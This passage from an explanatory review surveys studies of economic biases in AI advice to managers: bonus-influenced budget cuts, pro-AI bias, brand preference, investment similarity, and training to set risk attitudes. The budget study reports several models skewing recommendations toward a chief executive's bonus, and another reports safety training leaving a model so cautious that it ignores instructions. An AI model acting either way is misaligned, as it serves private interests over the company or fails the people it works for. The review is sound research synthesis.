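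So and Imas tested eight models in April 2026, with 5,757 successful trials. They scored each recommendation from 0 for keeping the whole budget to 100 for cutting all of it. When the company was about to miss the target, the average score rose by 8.1 points if the model reported to the chief executive, 3.5 if to the board and 4.3 if to the auditor. On a $75,000 budget, 8.1 points is about $6,100.

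Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a company has other reasons to care about missing an earnings target. For this reason, So and Imas focus on the difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor. That difference is 3.8 points, or about $2,900 on the same budget, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.065 in a one-sided test). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gives a slightly larger and clearer difference of 4.2 points (p = 0.027).

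Two further checks support the idea that the bonus matters. When the decision concerned equipment, which doesn't affect operating income in the same way, missing the target made no detectable difference. In the other check, the model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went to either the chief executive or another executive. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive received the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive did. This is probably the best evidence of loyalty to a supervisor, since only the recipient of the bonus changed. However, the test covered only four models.

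A follow-up experiment fits the loyalty explanation less well. In it, So and Imas told the models exactly how much future value the company would lose by cutting research. The gap between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor grew to 7.8 points. But the prospect of missing the bonus raised the recommended cut by only 0.9 points under the chief executive, while it lowered the cut by 6.9 points under the auditor. Most of the gap therefore came from greater caution when advising the auditor. The 7.8-point gap excludes DeepSeek R1, whose results went sharply the other way. Including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

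In the main experiment, five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Five out of eight isn't an estimate of how common the problem is, since So and Imas chose these models partly because pilot tests suggested they would respond differently.

A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's profit could easily create the same situation by uploading her pay plan with the budget. Asking the model to disclose conflicts of interest reduced the effect by about a quarter across the four models in the matched test, but that reduction could be due to chance. Telling it that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation reduced the effect by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9. She could also leave the pay plan out, since the model doesn't need it to judge a research project.

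### AI at the top of the list

The strategy and budget tests gave the models a fixed decision, but when a manager asks for the five best business ideas, the model also decides which options she will consider. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) studied how often artificial intelligence appears in such lists.

The researchers wrote 20 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, with five wordings of each, and asked eleven models for ranked lists of five. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, all from mid-2026. The models answered at temperature zero, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum.

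AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did, with an average position of 1.23. It was in about 99% of the lists for study and start-ups, 61% of those for careers and 41% of those for investments. The rate for investments was lower partly because one question asked for the best asset classes, and AI isn't an asset class. Across models, the share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86%.

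These figures measure *prominence*, meaning how often AI appears and how high it ranks. They don't show a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs in a list of the best start-up ideas. If AI is the best field for a new company in 2026, a model that always ranks it first is giving good advice. The wording of the questions may also have raised the figures. They all asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at the present time, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

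### Testing for bias with real records

To test for bias, Trabelsi and colleagues used records of 2,004 US jobs with known salaries. Half were AI jobs, matched to the other half by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. Eleven models estimated each salary from the job's title and other details. They overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the other salaries by 3.5%. After adjusting for the matching, the difference was 7.5 percentage points, and all eleven models erred in the same direction.

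A second test changed only the job title. Trabelsi and colleagues took 495 pairs of matched jobs, each with one AI job and one other job, and asked for estimates with the titles swapped. Giving a job the AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore exaggerated the difference by

1.102 / 1.027 − 1 ≈ 7.3%

If a manager plans to pay an analyst $100,000, adding "AI" to the job title could raise the model's salary estimate to about $110,000, compared with about $103,000 based on the records. But the test replaced the whole title, so words other than "AI" may have contributed to the increase.

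The salary benchmark uses the *prevailing wage*, an official standard for an occupation, area and skill level, which can be lower than what the employer actually pays. If employers pay AI staff further above this standard than other staff, some of the apparent bias is a real difference in pay. The title test still shows that the models treat an AI title as worth more, but the measured size of the error depends on how well the prevailing wage reflects real salaries.

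Trabelsi and colleagues' other benchmark avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular US college programmes awarded in a year, given information such as the previous year's number. The researchers compared AI programmes with similar programmes in other computing subjects and measured the error as

log[(1 + estimated number) / (1 + actual number)]

Adding 1 allows the formula to handle the 209 of 608 cases in which a programme awarded nothing. The models' overestimates were 28% larger for AI programmes than for the others, and again the difference was in the same direction for all eleven models.

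The figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. It fell to 15% when the researchers used only programmes with a record for the previous year, so much of the overestimate may come from new programmes, where the models had to guess how quickly student numbers would grow. The result is still better evidence of bias than the lists, because comparison with the records shows that the estimates were wrong, and more wrong for AI.

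The two benchmarks don't prove that models put AI at the top of the lists because of the same bias that makes them overestimate AI salaries. A model that overestimates these salaries can still be right about the best start-up idea. But a manager who asks for a list and then for salary estimates may get a prominent recommendation to hire AI staff and an inflated estimate of their salaries.

### Known brands and better products

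In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a well-known brand name affects which product a model recommends. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredient description. In each list, one product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

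This dominance faded quickly once the products differed. In comparisons between one real and one invented brand, the invented brand won between 4% and 6% of the time when the products were identical. It won between 64% and 80% of the time when it had the smallest advantage tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. Chu and Hou estimate that it would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars or a 7.3% lower price. When one product was clearly better, the models nearly always chose it, whatever the brand.

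The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When its rating advantage was smallest, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. A manager using Claude could therefore miss a slightly better product from an unknown company, while one using GPT-4o mini probably wouldn't.

Choosing the known brand can be defensible when everything else is equal. A familiar company has a reputation to lose, and a buyer who has never heard of the alternatives might reasonably make the same choice. Recommending the known brand over a product with better ratings and the same price would be harder to defend.

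Across all the experiments in this part of the study, product features explained 82% of the variation in rankings, position in the list explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%. These shares depend on the products Chu and Hou chose, because brand explains less when products differ more in price and quality. They found a similar pattern for batteries and USB cables, so the result isn't limited to products whose quality is hard to judge.

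Marketing claims could also overcome the advantage of a known brand. Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added authoritative claims, including invented clinical evidence, to the unknown brand's description. The unknown brand then won 73% of the time overall, about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. It won 99% of the time with Gemini, 69% with GPT-4o mini and 55% with Claude. More aggressive claims raised GPT-4o mini's figure to 93% and lowered Claude's to 9%. Sales pressure, such as a warning about limited stock, had little effect on Claude or Gemini and somewhat more on GPT-4o mini.

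A manager might therefore want to add such claims to her product descriptions, but the advantage largely disappears if everyone does this. In lists of ten products, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 20% when one competitor used authoritative language, and recovered to 94% when all nine competitors did.

These experiments always supplied the options and included at most one real brand. The results can be quite different when the model has to name products itself. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) asked six models for recommendations in various product categories and found that they often left out large, established brands. They tended to favour expensive brands over mass-market ones for cordless drills and hiking jackets, but not in every category.

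Describing the buyer's needs brought some of the missing brands into the recommendations. The models already had information about these brands but didn't recommend them when a request named only a product category. The manager should therefore state her budget and what the product is for, rather than ask for "the best drill". She can also name a few alternatives and ask the model to compare them.

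### The same stocks for different investors

A model could also give similar investment suggestions to people with very different aims. Steven Edwards tested this in *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?*. He had GPT-4o play 100 investors with different philosophies, such as value investing, momentum investing and betting against the crowd. Each investor picked 50 US stocks, and Edwards formed a portfolio from the 50 stocks picked most often.

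All 50 stocks belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. When Edwards asked GPT-4o for stocks without giving it an investor to play, 46 of the 50 it chose (92%) were also in the portfolio from the 100 investors. Samples of 25 investors reproduced about 88% of the full group's portfolio.

Edwards concludes that the artificial crowd mostly picked the companies that receive the most media coverage. The 92% overlap is good evidence that the personas added little to the final portfolio. The 88% figure is less informative, because the most popular choices in any fairly large group become stable after enough people have voted. The individual lists were also more varied than the final portfolio suggests. Together they contained 1,059 different stocks, but Edwards kept only the 50 most popular. Without a comparable group of human investors, the test can't show whether people would have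 agreed any less.

Weighted by company size, the portfolio returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. After Edwards adjusted for six common sources of return, it still had an advantage of about 10 percentage points a year. He attributes this mainly to large technology companies, whose share prices rose sharply during the AI boom. This single period doesn't show that GPT-4o can pick stocks.

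*One Size Fits None* (2026) compared the portfolios that models recommended to different clients, using the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of investments two portfolios share divided by the number that appear in either. If two clients each receive ten investments and six are the same, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. GPT-4o produced the most client-specific portfolios, while models from the newer GPT-5.4 family gave different clients more similar advice.

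Access to web search made the portfolios more diversified in all four models tested. For the GPT-5.4 models, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike, apparently because the searches led to the same current products. The similarity between clients' portfolios hardly changed for GPT-4o. A portfolio can therefore be well diversified even if many people receive nearly the same one.

### Shared defaults and family differences

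The best-supported defaults across companies' models are that they feature AI prominently in open lists and overestimate AI salaries and degree numbers. Trabelsi and colleagues found these tendencies in every model they tested, including several from mid-2026. Models in the strategy study also broadly favored distinctive products, helping workers rather than replacing them, and planning for the long term. GPT-4o's reversal in the pilot makes it less clear how well these strategic preferences hold when a model is given a detailed description of a company. All five models in the responsibility study endorsed green cooperation, but only in questionnaire answers.

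Other tendencies have appeared in only one company's models or in some of the models tested.

| Tendency | Where it appeared | Where it was weaker or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Competing rather than collaborating with rivals | DeepSeek | The other models in the strategy study |
| Refusing to argue for an unfashionable strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| Keeping a known brand despite a slightly better rival | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash |
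| Agreeing that stockholders come first | Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 7B |
| Larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus is at risk | Five of eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini |

Almost every entry in this table is based on a single model from each company, so none of these tendencies is yet established for a whole model family. The tendency to give different clients similar portfolios is a partial exception, because it appeared in several GPT-5.4 models. But GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, behaved differently, so a manager can't assume from the company alone that her model has the same defaults as an earlier one.

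## Where the tilts come from and how far they can be changed

A language model's tilts, such as its attitude to risk or its discount rate, must arise in training, because nobody sets them by hand. Researchers have suggested four sources: the text used in pre-training, human feedback, safety training, and training in step-by-step reasoning. Testing whether one of them matters requires changing it while holding the others fixed. Many studies of economic choices instead measure finished models and suggest a cause afterwards.

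### Explanations based on finished models

The training text is an obvious possible source of the tilts, because models learn by predicting it. Romasanta and colleagues used it to explain why models recommend fashionable strategies. It could also explain why AI comes first in so many lists of business ideas, since much recent business writing is about AI. But the people who rate models' answers during training may also like AI suggestions. A finished model has been trained on both the text and the ratings, so its lists can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to ask one model the same salary questions before and after each stage of training and see when it starts to overestimate AI salaries.

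In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about the models they tested. Larger and newer models may give more human-like answers about preferences because developers rely more on human feedback when training them. They may give more rational answers about beliefs because more data and computing power help them recognise statistical facts. Both ideas are plausible, but a newer model differs from its predecessor in many ways. Sun and colleagues also suggest that risk attitudes come from human feedback and from stories about human decisions, but their experiment doesn't test this.

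*Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer to isolating a stage of training. It compares open-weight models with their *base* versions, which haven't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models answer questions in which a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Later training moved Llama, and to a smaller extent Qwen, towards allowing the personal preference, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm. The questions aren't about money, and the comparison doesn't separate human feedback from the other things developers do after pre-training. Still, these results give good reason to doubt that later training pushes every company's models in the same direction.

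The best evidence on step-by-step reasoning comes from Ge and colleagues, who compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models. The reasoning versions came much closer to maximising the expected payoff. Asking an ordinary model to reason is different from training it to do so. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to reason, estimated risk aversion rose in two and fell in two.

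### Training for ethical behaviour

Safety training is the only possible cause that researchers have varied directly while measuring investment choices. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) first measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and compared them with a public safety ranking. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but the relationship was weak. Safety rank explained about 9% of the variation in the models' rankings on a risk questionnaire and about 8% in their rankings on a choice between stocks and bonds.

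They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on 178 pairs of answers about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the preferred answer is a refusal. Mistral changed the most on the ethical questions, and its economic choices changed too.

| Task | Scale | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|
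| Rate your willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet part of $10 on a gamble | $0 to $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Pick one of six gambles, from safest to riskiest | 1 to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Divide money between a stock fund and government bonds | 0 to 10, with 10 all in stocks | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The gamble in the second row offers a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet therefore gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), and someone who only wanted the highest expected payoff would bet all $10. Mistral was already cautious by that standard, and the ethical training made it much more cautious. With $100 to bet, its average bet fell from $58.75 to $0.

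To estimate the effect across all five models, Ouyang and colleagues regressed the change in risk-taking on the change in the share of ethical questions answered correctly. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ethics score lowered risk-taking by between 2% and 8% of the scale, depending on the task. The 8% drop was in the gamble, where it amounts to about 81 cents of the $10.

This estimate depends heavily on Mistral, because it comes from only five models, though each answered 500 times, and Mistral's ethics score rose by about 47 points. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on all three principles, so the training had little room to raise its scores, and its attitude to risk barely changed either. The paper argues that GPT-4o's developer could still shift its risk attitude by changing its ethical training, which may be true but isn't shown by this experiment.

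It is also unclear whether training simply made Mistral more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse and repeated the gamble. The original Mistral bet $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78, respectively. After training on all three principles, it bet $1.05 with no instruction and nothing under any of the three instructions, so even telling it to love risk lowered its bet. The researchers interpret this as caution that prompts can't easily override, but the identical bets could also mean that the model had become worse at following instructions. The version trained only on harmlessness did respond to the instructions, with bets ranging from $0.10 to $9.00.

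Other results also suggest the training had broader effects. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, though its score on an intelligence test hardly moved. Ouyang and colleagues compared each trained model with its original. Also comparing the trained models with copies trained on the same number of unrelated examples would help to show how much of the shift comes from the ethical content.

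*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, suggested that the reward function in safety training may favour low-risk actions. This can't explain the 2025 results, because that experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without a reward function. The model may instead have learned from the refusals that declining is usually the right answer, and betting nothing is a way of declining.

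The same problem affects a more realistic test. The researchers had Mistral read earnings-call transcripts from large American companies and predict whether each company would change its capital spending. The scores ran from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 after training on all three principles. Ouyang and colleagues call the trained model too cautious. But pessimistic forecasts would have scored below zero, while "no change" and "no information" both scored zero, so the model may have just stopped predicting changes in either direction.

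All five fine-tuned models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unknown whether the effect would be as large in the models of December 2026. At least one recent commercial assistant, GPT-5.1, was close to risk neutral in Ge and colleagues' gambles when the prompt stated the odds.

### Telling a model to be rational

The easiest way to change a tilt, whatever its cause, is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second figure is less certain. Telling the models to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points.

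The models also labeled each answer as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor sentence raised the share labeled analytical by 11.4 percentage points, and answers with that label were about 40 points more likely to be rational. The product of these two effects is 4.6 points, roughly the whole effect of the sentence. This fits the evidence that calculation makes choices more rational, but the models' labels may be wrong about how they reached their answers.

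Longer instructions did no better. Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility (list the possible levels of wealth, find the utility of each, weight it by its probability, and add up the results), but it did not reduce the biases. When they added a summary of prospect theory with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. The description of human mistakes may have served as a guide to the expected answer, although Bini and colleagues attribute the result to too much information. They tested both methods on only three questions.

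An instruction to be rational doesn't determine how much risk a model should take, even if the model follows it perfectly. Expected utility theory requires consistent choices but allows any degree of risk aversion. The four-step procedure required a concave utility function, which means some risk aversion, but didn't specify how much, so the manager would still be relying on the model's default.

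### Stating the number

Models follow a preference much better when it comes with a number. In the patience test by Fish and colleagues, every model tested for competency scored at least 0.94 when the prompt gave the user's interest rate, even though the models' own implied rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%.

The manager's project, which returns $140 on $100 after five years, breaks even at a discount rate of 6.7%, so the models' default rates lead to different decisions about it. If she states a rate, the decision depends much more on that rate than on which model she uses. At 6%, the $140 is worth $104 today, and any model that applies the rate correctly will accept the project. At 10%, it is worth $85, and every model should reject the project.

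A numerical attitude to risk can work in a prompt too. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested this with two Qwen and two Gemma models of between 9 and 31 billion parameters. The prompt described a risk-averse character and gave its utility function:

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is an amount in dollars. A chooser with this function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. It values a 50% chance of any sum, however large, at no more than $69, which would be absurd for a company. Dhoot and colleagues chose such strong caution for a safety reason. An AI agent with harmful goals might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people if it saw little value in gambling for more. All four models followed the description readily.

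A firm can therefore largely get a model to follow a stated preference, at least for simple decisions, but it can't state every preference. Ouyang and colleagues compare this to writing a contract, because nobody can foresee every situation it should cover. If the manager gives a discount rate but says nothing about risk, the model will apply her rate with its default attitude to risk. She should first specify the trade-offs that could cost her the most, such as the largest loss the company can survive.

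### Fine-tuning to a target

Prompting works only while the instruction is there. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the preference remains when the prompt doesn't mention it. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, the measure of risk aversion in their portfolio formula. For each pair of plans, they calculated the log odds that a chooser with the desired value β* should have:

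target gap = κ × [Δμ − β* × Δ(σ² + μ²)]

Δ is plan A's figure minus plan B's, and κ sets how decisive the model should be. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the model's logit gap and the target gap.

In the earlier pair of plans, the risky plan (A) has a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation, and the safe plan (B) has a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation. A's return is 6 points higher, and its σ² + μ² is 1,233 higher. With κ = 1, the target gap is 5.88 for a β* of 0.0001 and 0.45 for a β* of 0.0045. The trained model should therefore pick A 99.7% of the time with the lower β* and 61% of the time with the higher one.

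Buchanan and Foster then re-estimated β and κ on menus they hadn't used in training. The last column below shows the result of applying those estimates to the same two plans at temperature 1.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Target β | Estimated β | Estimated κ | Predicted chance of picking the risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.009 | 0.039 | 45% |
| Nearly risk neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 99.7% |
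| More risk averse | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.719 | 57% |

The match is very close. The paper incorrectly says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Its published standard errors put each target more than three standard errors from its estimate. But the misses are too small to matter in practice. For these two plans, the larger miss is equivalent to about 0.07 percentage points of expected return.

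Both targets are below the original model's β of 0.009, so the experiment made Llama less cautious each time and doesn't show how well training could make it more cautious. Training also made the model far more decisive, because the original's κ was so low that it chose between these plans almost at random. Much of the change a manager would notice comes from κ rather than β.

Fine-tuning also nearly removed the tendency to favour one label when two plans are identical. But the model with the higher target became more sensitive to irrelevant third options (its independence score fell from 0.92 to 0.80).

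### Whether a trained preference carries over

Buchanan and Foster trained and tested Llama on the same kind of question, which offered two plans and asked for a one-letter answer. A company would also want the preference to hold in a written budget. Dhoot and colleagues studied whether preferences carry over to other kinds of tasks by comparing two ways of training their four models. Some versions learned directly from menus of gambles with stated odds. The others learned a character from 960 open-ended situations, such as personal finance decisions and charity grants, none of which included such menus.

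In character training, the model answers a question, and a frozen copy of it scores every token of the answer. The copy has the character description in its prompt. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, until the model behaves as if the description were always in its own prompt. The two Gemma models came close to matching their prompted copies on the menus, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The Gemma models changed little during the first two million or so tokens of training, so a short trial could have made the method look like a failure.

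Models trained on menus often did badly without them. When they had to divide a budget freely, they often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble. Across four tests with altered formats, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained versions. The 90% and 95% are the best results from twelve character descriptions, so a typical description would probably do worse. For Gemma, menu training did at least as well as character training.

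The wording of the character mattered too. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better in all four models than procedures for handling particular situations, and adding worked examples often made the results worse. The effect could also be too strong. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. It seems to have learned to avoid risk without learning how much risk to accept.

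Training also had an unintended effect: all four models became more inclined to choose short-term rewards. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A manager who trains a model to be careful with the company's money could therefore also make it less patient, and should measure both tilts afterwards.

### Drift between versions

A firm can also get a new tilt when its supplier replaces the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that models from the same family can differ greatly in their attitude to risk, and warn that an unannounced update could make a strategy tuned to the old version work less well. Patience can change too. In the patience results, $140 in five years is worth $107 today at Gemini 2.5 Pro's implied discount rate, but only $80 at Gemini 3 Pro Preview's. If a manager upgraded from one to the other without stating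 a rate, a project that costs $100 now and returns $140 in five years could go from acceptable to unacceptable.

Researchers face the same difficulty. Buchanan and Foster tested a dated version of GPT-4o, which others can request again, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite they used Google's label "gemini-flash-lite-latest", which could later point to a different model. Models can also become unavailable. By July 2024, the hosting service Replicate had withdrawn two of the 30 models in the 2024 version of Ouyang and colleagues' study.

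Some remedies carry over to a new model better than others. Fine-tuning applies to only one set of weights, so the firm has to repeat the training and the measurements for each new model. A stated discount rate carries over much more easily, because models from several companies and generations applied one accurately. For anything she doesn't state, the manager can use a dated version where the supplier offers one, and test any new version on a fixed set of typical decisions before switching. She should ask each question many times, with the options in both orders. If the old version recommends the safe plan 60% of the time and the new one 75%, she could easily miss the change with ten answers from each, but would usually detect it with 200 from each.

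## What a shared tilt does across thousands of firms

A manager can test her own model and correct for its tilt, but she can't do the same for other firms. If thousands of firms ask similar models similar questions, even a small tilt could push a whole market in one direction. No one seems to have measured this effect directly. Researchers have measured some of the factors behind it, such as how many executives use AI and how often different models make the same mistake. The rest is inferred, much of it by arithmetic.

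### The average shift

Suppose firms have to choose between selling a premium product and a low-cost one. Without advice, 60% would choose premium. A model recommends premium 95% of the time, so the gap is 35 percentage points. Across all firms, the advice moves the share choosing premium by

average shift = (share of firms consulting) × (share following the advice) × (gap between the model's choice and the firm's own)

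If half of all firms consult the model and 30% of those follow it, the shift is 0.5 × 0.3 × 35 = 5.25 points, and 65.25% of firms choose premium.

The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula, so the shift is the same for 1,000 firms as for 100,000. Independent mistakes by managers, by contrast, increasingly cancel out as the number of firms grows, because some managers wrongly choose premium and others wrongly choose low-cost.

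The formula assumes that the firms following the advice would otherwise have chosen like everyone else. But managers may mostly follow advice they already agreed with. If the gap among followers were only 10 points, the shift would be 1.5 points.

### Correlated error

A tilt pushes in the same direction every time. Firms can also make the same mistake without any tilt, for example if a model overestimates demand for one product this year and underestimates demand for another next year. Such errors average out over many decisions, but in any single decision they push many firms the same way. The spread they cause is

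variance of the average = s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Here, s is the standard deviation of one firm's choice, N is the number of firms, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two firms' choices. The formula comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs², then dividing by N². For a choice between two equally likely options, s is 50 percentage points.

| Number of firms | Standard deviation of the average at ρ = 0 | Standard deviation of the average at ρ = 0.2 | Average shift from the tilt |
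|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 26.5 points | 5.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 22.4 points | 5.25 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 22.4 points | 5.25 points |

A correlation of 0.2 is high for the uptake assumed above. Suppose each firm copies the model's answer with probability q and otherwise decides by its own coin toss, and the model gives every firm the same answer. Two firms' choices are then linked only if both copy the model, so ρ = q². If 50% of firms consult the model and 30% of those follow it, q is 0.15 and ρ is about 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of 7.7 points for 1,000 firms. A correlation of 0.2 would require about 45% of firms to copy the model.

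In a single decision, a shared error could easily outweigh the 5.25-point tilt. Over 100 unrelated decisions, the average error would shrink to about 0.8 points, while the tilt would stay at 5.25.

Randomness in the model's sampling doesn't add to the correlation between firms. If a model is nearly indifferent between options and the software makes a separate draw for each firm, those draws are independent. Changing the model is more dangerous because it can alter the advice to thousands of firms in the same week.

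### How many firms ask and how many follow

Many firms use AI, but much less is known about its use for strategic advice. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that over two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, with average use of 1.5 hours. The most common use was generating text, which could include both market plans and routine emails. Fish and colleagues cite usage data in which only 5.9% of conversations with Claude related to business or finance.

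Estimates of adoption also differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey that estimated that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025. With the other two inputs unchanged, the average shift would be 1.9 points if 18% of firms consulted a model and 7.2 points if 69% did. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of the economy affected is probably larger than the share of firms that use it.

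The share of firms that follow the advice is harder to estimate. In August 2026, the workplace research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who already used AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who weren't managers. The executives' figure is close to the 30% in the example, but Peck points out that the survey didn't cover whether they act on AI advice when the decision matters. The share who follow it could be lower, since 81% of the executives said they usually or always check its output. It could also be higher, since executives in the same survey were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted, according to *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026).

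A field experiment gives better evidence, because it recorded what business owners did. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly divided 640 small-business owners in Kenya into two groups. One group got a GPT-4 assistant that gave business advice over WhatsApp, and the other got links to standard training guides. Nearly 90% of the owners with the assistant asked it questions, and those who did received more than 20 pieces of advice on average.

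The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

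Otis and colleagues also searched the owners' descriptions of what they had changed for mentions of discounts or advertising. Among the weaker businesses, access to the assistant raised the share mentioning either one by 12 percentage points, from 41%. The share fell by 4.5 points among the stronger businesses and rose by 3.7 points across all owners, but either of these changes could be due to chance. The 3.7-point figure is the closest to a direct measurement of the average shift, because it already reflects how many owners asked for advice, how many followed it, and what they would have done anyway. These results show that a large change in half the firms can be hard to detect in the whole group.

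These owners worked in many trades all over Kenya, so most of them probably weren't competing with each other. The trial therefore can't show what happens when every shop on a street gets the same advice to cut prices.

### When the same choice pays less

Choices are *strategic substitutes* if they pay less the more other firms make them. Suppose 1,000 firms share a premium market worth 600 and a low-cost market worth 400, with each market divided equally among the firms in it. When 600 firms choose premium and 400 choose low-cost, every firm earns 1 and none has a reason to switch. A shift of 5.25 points changes this:

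| | Premium firms | Earnings of each | Low-cost firms | Earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 600 | 1.00 | 400 | 1.00 |
| With the model | 652.5 | 0.92 | 347.5 | 1.15 |

(The half firm is an average.) Total earnings are still 1,000, so the firms as a group lose nothing. The 150 firms that follow the model earn 0.93 on average, while the other 850 earn 1.01. Following the model's advice would not have hurt any one of the 150 firms acting alone, but it costs them about 7% of their earnings when they all do it.

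The other 850 firms also have a good reason to undo the shift. Of these, 510 chose premium, and each could earn about 25% more by moving to the low-cost market. If about one in ten moved, the market would return to 600 premium firms and 400 low-cost firms, and the tilt would affect only which firms sold which product. The other firms could offset the tilt completely until about 63% of all firms followed the model, after which the followers alone would overfill the premium market. The correction takes time, because firms have to notice the difference in earnings and may have to replace equipment or rebuild a brand.

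Shared advice can also make the firms as a group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can happen even when the advice is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either its own reviewer or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

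Suppose only one of three candidates is any good. A firm's own reviewer ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. The chances of hiring her are then:

| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 41.3% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its own reviewer | 44.4% | 39.6% | 84.0% |
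| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If firm 2 uses its own reviewer, firm 1 raises its chance from 41.3% to 44.4% by switching to the algorithm. If firm 2 uses the algorithm, firm 1 gets 40.0% with it and 39.6% without it. So both use the algorithm, and both end up with 40.0% instead of 41.3%. If the first firm to hire makes a mistake, a second firm with its own reviewer gets a fresh chance to spot the good candidate, whereas one using the same ranking takes the next name on the list.

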